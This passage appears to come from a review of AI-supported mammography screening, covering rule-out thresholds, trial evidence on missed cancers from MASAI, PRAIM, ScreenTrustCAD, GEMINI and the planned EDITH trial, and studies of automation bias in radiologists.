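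The interval cancers should be counted separately. The radiologists had not diagnosed them at screening either, so leaving those mammograms unread would not have changed the outcome for these women. Adding the 625 interval cancers to the 107 would make the switch look seven times as harmful as it is. On the researchers' figures, double reading found 76.7 per cent of all the cancers. It would have found 75.3 per cent if nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of mammograms, and 71.3 per cent if nobody had read the lowest-scoring 90 per cent.

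Interval cancers still matter for judging how well the software detects cancer and for deciding how a programme could use the time it saves. A second score, designed to pick out suspicious cases, placed 344 of the 1,812 interval cancers among the highest-scoring 3 per cent of examinations. Both radiologists had rated 226 of these as negative. Some of these women might have been diagnosed earlier if a radiologist had looked again, but the researchers did not check whether the high scores came from the right part of the breast.

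### Counting only the misses that the software adds

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, turn this distinction into three measures for choosing a rule-out threshold, the score below which no radiologist reads the mammogram:

- The gross false omission rate is the share of ruled-out women who have cancer.
- The net rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway.
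- The adjusted net rate also subtracts cancers that radiologists might newly find among the remaining mammograms, because they have fewer to read and more of them contain cancer.

The researchers applied the framework to 114,229 mammograms from one US centre, 864 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The scores came from Mirai, an open-source model that combines a CNN with a transformer. At a threshold of 0.20, the software ruled out 75 per cent of the mammograms, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had already missed 82 of these, so the software would add 141 misses. Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers among the mammograms that the software did not rule out. If they now found 30 per cent of those, or about 20, the net increase in misses would fall to 121.

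At a threshold of 0.05, the software ruled out 36 per cent of the mammograms. These contained 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had found. In the remaining mammograms, radiologists had missed 129 cancers. Finding 30 per cent of those would add 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost, so Bernstein and colleagues report no additional missed cancers.

That result assumes that radiologists would find 30 per cent of the cancers they had previously missed. If they found only 10 per cent, the programme could rule out about 21 per cent of mammograms without a net increase in misses. At 70 per cent, it could rule out 53 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues say that an experiment with radiologists would have to establish the true figure. Even without a net increase in misses, the 30 women whose cancers go unnoticed would not be the same women as the 39 who gain an earlier diagnosis.

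The researchers chose the 0.20 threshold by maximising Youden's J and call it mathematically optimal. For rule-out software, a false positive is a healthy mammogram that a radiologist still has to read. At this prevalence, maximising Youden's J gives the optimal threshold only if missing a cancer is as bad as about 131 unnecessary readings.

### An exchange rate taken from radiologists

Researchers can also infer from radiologists' decisions how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers, but each additional cancer brings more false alarms than the last. If experienced radiologists stop at the right point, the number of false alarms that come with the last cancer they find shows how many they think it is worth. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson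 and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier estimate of 162 false alarms per cancer for the United States and calculated 111 for European double reading. Most of these researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration.

These rates let us compare Bernstein and colleagues' two thresholds by net benefit. The table shows net benefit for the whole group, using their counts and assuming that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as before.

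| | No rule-out | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read | 114,229 | 73,102 | 29,009 |
| Cancers found at screening | 716 | 686 | 575 |
| False alarms | 9,176 | 6,732 | 3,373 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 49 false alarms | 529 | 549 | 506 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 162 false alarms | 659 | 644 | 554 |

At an exchange rate of 49, the cautious threshold is better than having radiologists read everything, and the Youden threshold is worse. At 162, having radiologists read everything is the best of the three options. These comparisons don't include the value of the reading time saved, so a programme that is short of radiologists could reasonably choose the cautious threshold even at 162.

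Fan and colleagues reached a similar result with earlier Norwegian data and different software. Ruling out 70 per cent of the mammograms would have cut recalls from 3.2 to 1.2 per cent of women, but it would also have cut the cancers found by screening from 0.61 to 0.53 per cent of women. That avoids about 24 false alarms for each cancer missed, far fewer than 111. The researchers nevertheless describe the loss in their overall measure, about 10 per cent, as relatively small compared with the reduction in reading.

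Bernstein and colleagues object that such exchange rates are hard to define and may be hard to justify economically or ethically. The rate of 162 rests on the assumption that radiologists already make the best possible trade, though fear of lawsuits or a recall target may also influence them. But a rule that allows no additional misses also sets an exchange rate, because it implies that no amount of saved time or avoided false alarms could justify one extra missed cancer.

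### Who should choose the rate?

In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Birch, Creel and colleagues argue that thresholds built into diagnostic software are ethically problematic, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. At a 3 per cent risk of cancer, a parent of young children may want a biopsy, while an older patient may prefer monitoring. On this view, clinicians should find out what each patient values before using the software's score to make a decision.

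Setting the threshold by a patient's own preferences works best when she and her doctor are discussing a biopsy. In a screening programme, the software sorts the mammograms before anyone has spoken to the woman about her result. The programme also has a fixed number of radiologists and clinic appointments, so a low threshold for one woman can make another wait longer. Bernstein and colleagues therefore treat the rule-out threshold as a policy decision that should take account of patients' preferences, staffing, the law and the institution's tolerance of risk. They suggest that regulators could require a threshold that causes no net increase in missed cancers, based on local data.

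Unless someone deliberately chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, the software maker's default applies. Most existing software for cancer screening aims for roughly equal rates of false positives and false negatives, according to Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024), in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, error rates of 10 per cent on both sides mean 10 missed cancers and 990 false alarms per 10,000 people, which may not be the balance a programme wants. A maker can leave the decision open by publishing the number of misses and false alarms at several thresholds.

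### What patients and the public accept

Most study participants would accept many false alarms to avoid a missed disease. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* wanted the software set to high sensitivity, even after researchers explained that this would worry more healthy women. However, the number of false alarms people would accept varies enormously and depends on how researchers ask the question.

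In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer. The first found 85 per cent of cancers and the second 95 per cent, but the second raised more and more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, with medians of 4,250 among patients and 1,250 among professionals. A quarter of all participants preferred the more sensitive scan however many false alarms it caused.

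These figures are hard to take literally. After a negative result from the standard scan, about 1 person in 3,200 would still have cancer. Anyone willing to accept 4,250 false alarms per cancer should therefore skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. Participants may have compared percentages instead of numbers of people. They gave up 45 percentage points of specificity to find more cancers and 15 points to find more polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. That is a threefold difference, but because polyps are much more common than cancers, it works out at 2,250 false alarms per cancer and six per polyp.

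Other studies measure how many false alarms people would accept per death prevented. This differs from the number per cancer found, because finding a cancer does not always save a life. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports that participants accepted 205 false alarms per life saved. It cites one breast screening study in which the figure was 48, and another in which 63 per cent of women considered 500 or more reasonable.

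Dennison and colleagues asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between screening programmes that differed in deaths prevented, cancers prevented, overdiagnosis, false positives and false negatives. Their published results imply that participants weighed one false negative as heavily as roughly 9 to 15 false positives. This ratio is much lower than the other figures, partly because the survey listed deaths separately, so the ratio excludes the effect of a miss on survival. An average also describes these participants poorly, because about two-thirds strongly favoured screening even when it offered only harms, and only about a quarter weighed the benefits against the harms.

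Overdiagnosis had little influence on people's choices about screening, but many may not have understood it. In a survey cited by *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, at least half of participants said they would always attend screening, even if it overdiagnosed six cancers for each death it prevented. Only 33 per cent of them could identify the definition of overdiagnosis.

People also care who reads the image, whatever the error rates. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening, who strongly disliked the idea of software clearing very low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. To make up for it, results would have to arrive 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is two weeks. The researchers predict that using AI in ways the community dislikes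 could reduce participation by up to 22 per cent. People may not do what they say in a survey, but even a small fall would matter. If 2 per cent fewer women had attended in Norway, screening would have found about 120 fewer cancers, more than the 107 in the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of mammograms.

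## What have screening trials found about missed cancers?

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, were slightly rarer in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that radiologists can do 44 per cent less reading without a large rise in interval cancers. Studies in Germany, Sweden and Scotland also found more cancers at screening when radiologists used AI, but those results cannot show whether fewer interval cancers later appeared.

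### Why missed cancers take years to count

Women have a biopsy only if radiologists recall them, so on the day of screening, a cancer that every reader misses cannot be told apart from a correct negative result. The cancer enters the statistics only when it causes symptoms or a later screen finds it.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and the Transpara software read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The reported sensitivity of the three readers combined was 100 per cent because the researchers counted only cancers that at least one reader had flagged.

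In a retrospective test, researchers run the software on old mammograms and compare its scores with what later happened to the women. This is cheap and can include years of follow-up, but the original radiologists decided who had a biopsy. If the software flags a small cancer that they missed, and nobody diagnoses it during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm. The comparison also favours the readers who originally found the cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, reported that the software found fewer of the screen-detected cancers than the first reader, but more of the interval cancers.

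Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months in their retrospective test, and put sensitivity at 44 per cent for the first reader and 54 per cent for Google's system. The first reader's figure would have been much higher if they had counted only cancers found at screening. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* includes six studies with error rates, two of which counted only cancers found at screening.

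In a reader study, radiologists read a chosen set of old images with and without the software. This shows how the software changes their decisions, but the set usually contains a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see, and the radiologists know that their answers won't affect any patient's care.

In a prospective paired study, radiologists and software read the same new mammograms, and the clinic follows up suspicious findings from either. Researchers can count the cancers that each would have missed alone. Cancers that both missed still appear only later. Since every woman had both readings, researchers can't use those cancers to tell whether one way of reading is safer than the other.

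A randomised trial can show this because it assigns women to each kind of reading at random. The two groups should start with similar numbers of cancers, so a large enough difference in interval cancers must come from the reading.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of the two groups. They scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 with version 1.7 of Transpara, which Lehnen and colleagues describe as based on a CNN. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's marks on images that scored 8 or more.

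A score of 10 corresponds to roughly the riskiest tenth of mammograms. Reading that tenth twice and the rest once would take 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45 per cent. The actual reduction was 44 per cent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results after two years of follow-up. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), and the numbers of interval cancers come from *AI support in breast cancer screening* (Lund University).

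| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Recalls were 8 per cent more common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

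Most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the readers had the software's scores and marks. The trial tested these two differences from the other group together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

### Why the "12 per cent reduction" is not established

The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning that it did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper limit was below 1.20, the trial met its target, though narrowly. At that limit, AI-supported reading would lead to about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

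The ratio of 0.88 also led to the headlines about a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and Hall wrote that AI had "facilitated" the reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about four out of ten such trials (p = 0.41). Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

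MASAI was far too small to confirm a 12 per cent reduction. At these rates, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true reduction of that size.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer that were not luminal A, a slow-growing subtype (43 against 59). The last difference is proportionally the largest, but a confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 51 per cent fewer of these cancers to 8 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues present all three differences as descriptive.

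A reduction of about 12 per cent is still plausible. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a Swedish review of 429 interval cancers, which estimated that the software could have prevented 11 per cent of them if it flagged 4 per cent of women, and 19 per cent if it flagged 10 per cent, by marking the right spot on the earlier mammogram. Many of the rest were probably not visible to any reader, as in the Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues.

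### Many more cancers found, few fewer interval cancers

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that AI prevented a matching number of missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, as calculated from the published figures. With AI, there were about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

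If AI had prevented no interval cancers, both groups would have had 93, and sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78 per cent. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding extra cancers, and the rest from the lower number of interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

The groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group over the two years. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screen or later, or never found at all, which is called overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis only harms a woman, but finding a cancer one round early can spare her harsher treatment.

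Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is weak evidence of benefit, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The paper describes the fall in interval cancers as non-significant.

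### Germany, Sweden and Scotland

Three other prospective studies tested different ways of using AI. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose when to use Vara's CNN-based software. ScreenTrustCAD was a paired study in Sweden. GEMINI, in and around Aberdeen, combined live use of AI with simulations (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*).

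| | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 55,581 | 10,889 |
| Main use of the software | "Normal" tags and alerts | Replaces one of two radiologists | Extra check, plus simulated second reader |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| Change in recalls with AI | −2.5% | −4% | −0.8% |
| Interval cancers | Follow-up planned | No separate groups to compare | Follow-up planned |

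Some radiologists in PRAIM used the software mainly for mammograms already tagged "normal", so the AI group had fewer cancers to find. Before adjustment for this, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists read both with and without AI, which widened the gap from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000. Much of the gain therefore depends on the adjustment, though their checks supported the method.

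More than half of the extra cancers detected were carcinoma in situ of the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues accept that overdiagnosis is a concern and say that two to three years of follow-up will help measure it.

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a product from the company Lunit read every mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting discussed any that one of them had flagged. The researchers then worked out what each combination would have found. Sossavi and colleagues give the figures:

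| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the software | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the software | 4.84 | 3.1% |
| Software alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Replacing one of the two radiologists in double reading with the software would have found about 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, but would have missed about eight that only the replaced radiologist flagged.

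Keeping both radiologists and adding the software as a third reader avoids those losses but creates more work. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, this raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, recalls from 689 to 838 (about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer), and cases sent to the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine resembled the slow-growing luminal A type. The software alone would have missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. It would still have found 35 of the 40 faster-growing cancers, close to the 36 found by an average radiologist.

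GEMINI used software called Mia as a safety check after two radiologists had read each mammogram as usual. Mia flagged 1,345 mammograms that the radiologists had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these again, recalled 55 women and diagnosed 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. In four of the 11 cases, radiologists had already discussed the mammogram in the routine process and decided against recall.

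De Vries and colleagues also simulated saving work by having the software replace the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. Combined with the safety check, this would have cut readings by 19 to 31 per cent, depending on how many radiologists took part in each extra review. Without the safety check, this method would have found every cancer that routine double reading found. But the simulation assumes that the first radiologist would read just as carefully knowing that there would often be no second radiologist.

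Mia did not read 10.4 per cent of the mammograms it received, because they fell outside its approved use. A computer fault also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching it. The gain of one cancer per 1,000 women applies only to women whose images the software can read, so the gain across a whole programme would be smaller.

### Which way of using AI works best?

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations and grouped the studies by how each used the software. A ratio above 1 means more cancers or more recalls than with conventional reading.

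| Use of the software | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Replacing one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Showing marks during reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | No clear change |

Triage has the best results, with fewer recalls, a similar number of cancers detected and 44 to 70 per cent fewer initial readings. Replacing a reader saves less work than it seems to, because radiologists have to settle more disagreements. The figures for showing marks to radiologists come from only two studies.

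These ratios probably underestimate how many extra cancers AI can find. Most of the 13 studies were simulations on old mammograms, where cancers that only the software flagged count little or not at all, because nobody recalled those women for further tests. Such simulations can show that triage misses few of the cancers radiologists found, but they can hardly show that AI finds more. The only two prospective trials in the analysis, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, both found more cancers with AI.

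Ciurescu and colleagues separated studies by design instead. Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, gave a pooled detection ratio of 1.22 (1.08–1.37). MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study AI-STREAM gave 1.13 (0.83–1.55), but the researchers advise against using that average because the three studies tested different things. In Korea, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI-STREAM compared one radiologist using AI with one working alone. The researchers also warn against trusting the non-randomised studies more because their range is narrower, since detection may have risen for other reasons, such as radiologists gaining experience or the most willing ones choosing to use AI.

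### What the trials have not measured

No trial has yet shown that AI-supported reading changes the number of women who die of breast cancer. Trials usually count interval cancers instead, because these tend to be more aggressive and appear within a few years, while a difference in deaths takes much longer to show.

MASAI also covered only one round of screening. If AI mainly finds cancers one round early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. If the number does not fall in later rounds, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation for the extra cancers.

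The women studied so far come mostly from European programmes. The MASAI researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, and none of the 26 studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed had planned in advance to compare results by ethnicity. The one study that did compare them found the same disparities with AI as with double reading.

MASAI tested one version of Transpara on mammography machines from one manufacturer, so its results may not hold for other products or later versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 per cent, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 per cent. An update may therefore improve results on cancers that radiologists already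 find without helping to detect the ones they miss.

Local equipment can matter even more. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme where the maker's preset threshold would have recalled 48 per cent of women. Adjusting the threshold to local images cut the recall rate to 13 per cent, but a later software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled it.

### What EDITH is designed to answer

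A much larger British trial called EDITH should fill several of these gaps. It began recruiting in November 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets out three groups:

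- Two people read each mammogram without AI, as now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and the software acts as the second reader.
- The software scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and a very high score always leads to a further review.

Each centre's method is chosen at random for each clinic day, so all the women screened there that day are in the same group. Each of about 30 centres will use one product, also chosen at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that there were five products. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating companies' products on stored mammograms from the trial to compare how the products perform on each make of machine and in different groups of women.

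EDITH's two main outcomes are cancers found and women recalled. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the gain seen in MASAI's early results, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Women whose images the software cannot read will stay in the group they were assigned to, so EDITH's results, unlike GEMINI's, will reflect what a whole screening programme could achieve.

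The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so the first results will not establish how many cancers AI-supported reading misses. The researchers will count interval cancers over three years, along with the cancers found at the next screen. Recruitment is registered to run until November 2028, so this follow-up cannot finish before late 2031.

The count of interval cancers should be much more precise than MASAI's. At the usual English rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each group of 220,000 would have about 660. The margin of error on the ratio between the two groups would be roughly 11 per cent either way, compared with about 30 per cent in MASAI. Grouping women by clinic day could make it slightly wider. The trial would then have a better than even chance of detecting a true reduction of 12 per cent. Its registered outcomes do not include deaths from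 breast cancer.

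## Do clinicians catch the network's errors?

Clinicians catch some of a network's errors, but seeing its output can also make them miss disease they would have found alone. They also sometimes overrule the network when it is right. Human oversight is a safeguard only if clinicians make different mistakes from the network and know when to overrule it.

Suppose 100 women have cancer, the network misses ten of the cancers, and a radiologist working alone would miss 20. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the radiologist should find eight of the network's ten. But a cancer that is too faint for the network to detect is often hard for a person to see as well, so the radiologist might find only five. If a negative result from the network also makes the radiologist look less carefully, the number might fall to three. And if the radiologist dismisses three of the 90 cancers that the network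 marked, the two together find 90 cancers, the same number as the network alone.

Several of the studies below tested commercial products that may not be purely convolutional.

### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give less weight to contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

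| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we cannot tell how many of the 12 they would have rated wrongly anyway. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since confusing "normal" with "benign" makes no difference to the patient. The error rate of 30 per cent was artificially high, but it is hard to say how this affected the result. Frequent errors should make radiologists more suspicious, so they might follow a wrong suggestion even more readily from a system that was nearly always right.

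In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a real product from Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software had failed to mark 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six. Eye tracking showed that, with AI, their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images.

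The software's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, which the software had marked in three places with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

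Readers who gave the software's output exactly the weight it deserved would still do worse on the cases it gets wrong, and better on the rest, so doing worse on those cases does not prove that readers trust it too much. The net effect across all cases matters more for patients. Suppose 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer and the software marks 72 of the cancers. If readers' sensitivity for the other eight fell from 71 to 39 per cent, they would miss two or three more cancers. The software would offset this if its marks helped them find three more of the 72. The MASAI trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, suggests that a well-designed workflow can have a favourable net effect.

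In this example, a radiologist would see only one cancer that the software had failed to mark in every 1,250 mammograms. Radiologists therefore get very little practice at catching such cancers.

### Brain aneurysms and broken bones

False alarms can mislead less experienced radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without mdbrain, a commercial product that had raised false alarms on ten of the scans.

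Three of the radiologists had a year or less of experience with brain imaging. Without the software, they rated the falsely marked arteries "certainly normal" in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists rated the arteries "certainly normal" in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

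Many hospitals would accept the extra scans because the software also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69 to 100 per cent. But the researchers designed the test around false alarms, so it provides little evidence of whether readers would notice an aneurysm that the software missed. Many of the readers were not very worried about this, because they assumed the maker had tuned the product for high sensitivity.

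Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a CNN that performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations from a hospital. They showed its output to 94 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, 54 of them students. When the network was right, the participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified staff. These falls are weak evidence, because each person read only three examinations and many used a mobile phone.

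### Correct warnings that readers dismissed

Readers can also reject good advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. They saw the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial CNN, and could accept, reject or add to them. The table covers all their readings of breasts with cancer.

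| | Second reader found the cancer | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader had marked it | 303 | 13 |
| First reader had missed it | 20 | 32 |

The second readers missed a cancer 45 times. In 32 of these cases the first reader had missed it too, and in the other 13 the software had marked the cancer but the second reader dismissed the mark. Second readers never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked. They found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed, a net gain of seven, so the second reading raised sensitivity only from 85.9 to 87.8 per cent.

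In six of the 13 dismissals, the radiologist did not know that the mark came from software, so distrust of machines cannot fully explain the 13. Most of the dismissed cancers were small or subtle, with a median size of 11 mm. The software also raised more false alarms than the human first readers, which may have made its correct marks harder to recognise. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some of its boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the cancer.

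When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from the software rather than a colleague. The extra corrections mostly involved false alarms and did not make up for the software's lower specificity. Final accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the software as first reader and 85.0 per cent with a radiologist. In real screening, where cancer is much rarer and radiologists can usually compare earlier mammograms, the rates of correction and dismissal could be quite different.

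### Why accurate advice may not help

Even a network that outperforms most radiologists may not improve their diagnoses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to read with and without probabilities from Irvin and colleagues' CheXpert network. The network was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experts. The radiologists' average performance improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, but not when they saw the network's probabilities.

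The radiologists' estimates moved towards the network's output. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave this output too little weight and treated it as independent of their own estimates, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the second error matters. Suppose half of the patients have fluid around the lungs. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and estimates an 80 per cent chance of fluid, which is odds of 4 to 1. The network also gives 80 per cent. If its evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a chance of 94 per cent. But if the network responded to the same shadow, it adds no evidence and the chance is still 80 per cent, so a radiologist who multiplies the odds becomes too confident.

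A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit but isn't harmed by it, because their estimate still moves in the right direction. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can push the estimate past the right answer. In the experiment, the network's output helped when the network was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made confident ones less accurate.

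Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the network alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the network's output. This conclusion depends on the form of the network's output, which was only probabilities. Marks on the image might have helped more by pointing to something the radiologist had overlooked.

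The effect of AI also varies between radiologists, which an average doesn't show. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared 140 radiologists' probability estimates for 15 chest X-ray findings with an expert standard. Without AI, each radiologist's average error was between about 6 and 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI, the change in a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit.

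Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either. They can appear to, because someone who does badly on a set of cases by chance will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each radiologist's skill and benefit on separate cases, and the link between lower skill and greater benefit largely disappeared.

The size of the network's error mattered more. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the network's probability was within 20 points of the expert standard, but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Only 371 readings involved errors that large, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group.

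These results are consistent with the finding that experienced readers are better at resisting wrong suggestions. Yu and colleagues measured the average effect over all cases, and the network got most of those roughly right. Dratsch and Kim looked specifically at cases where the software was wrong.

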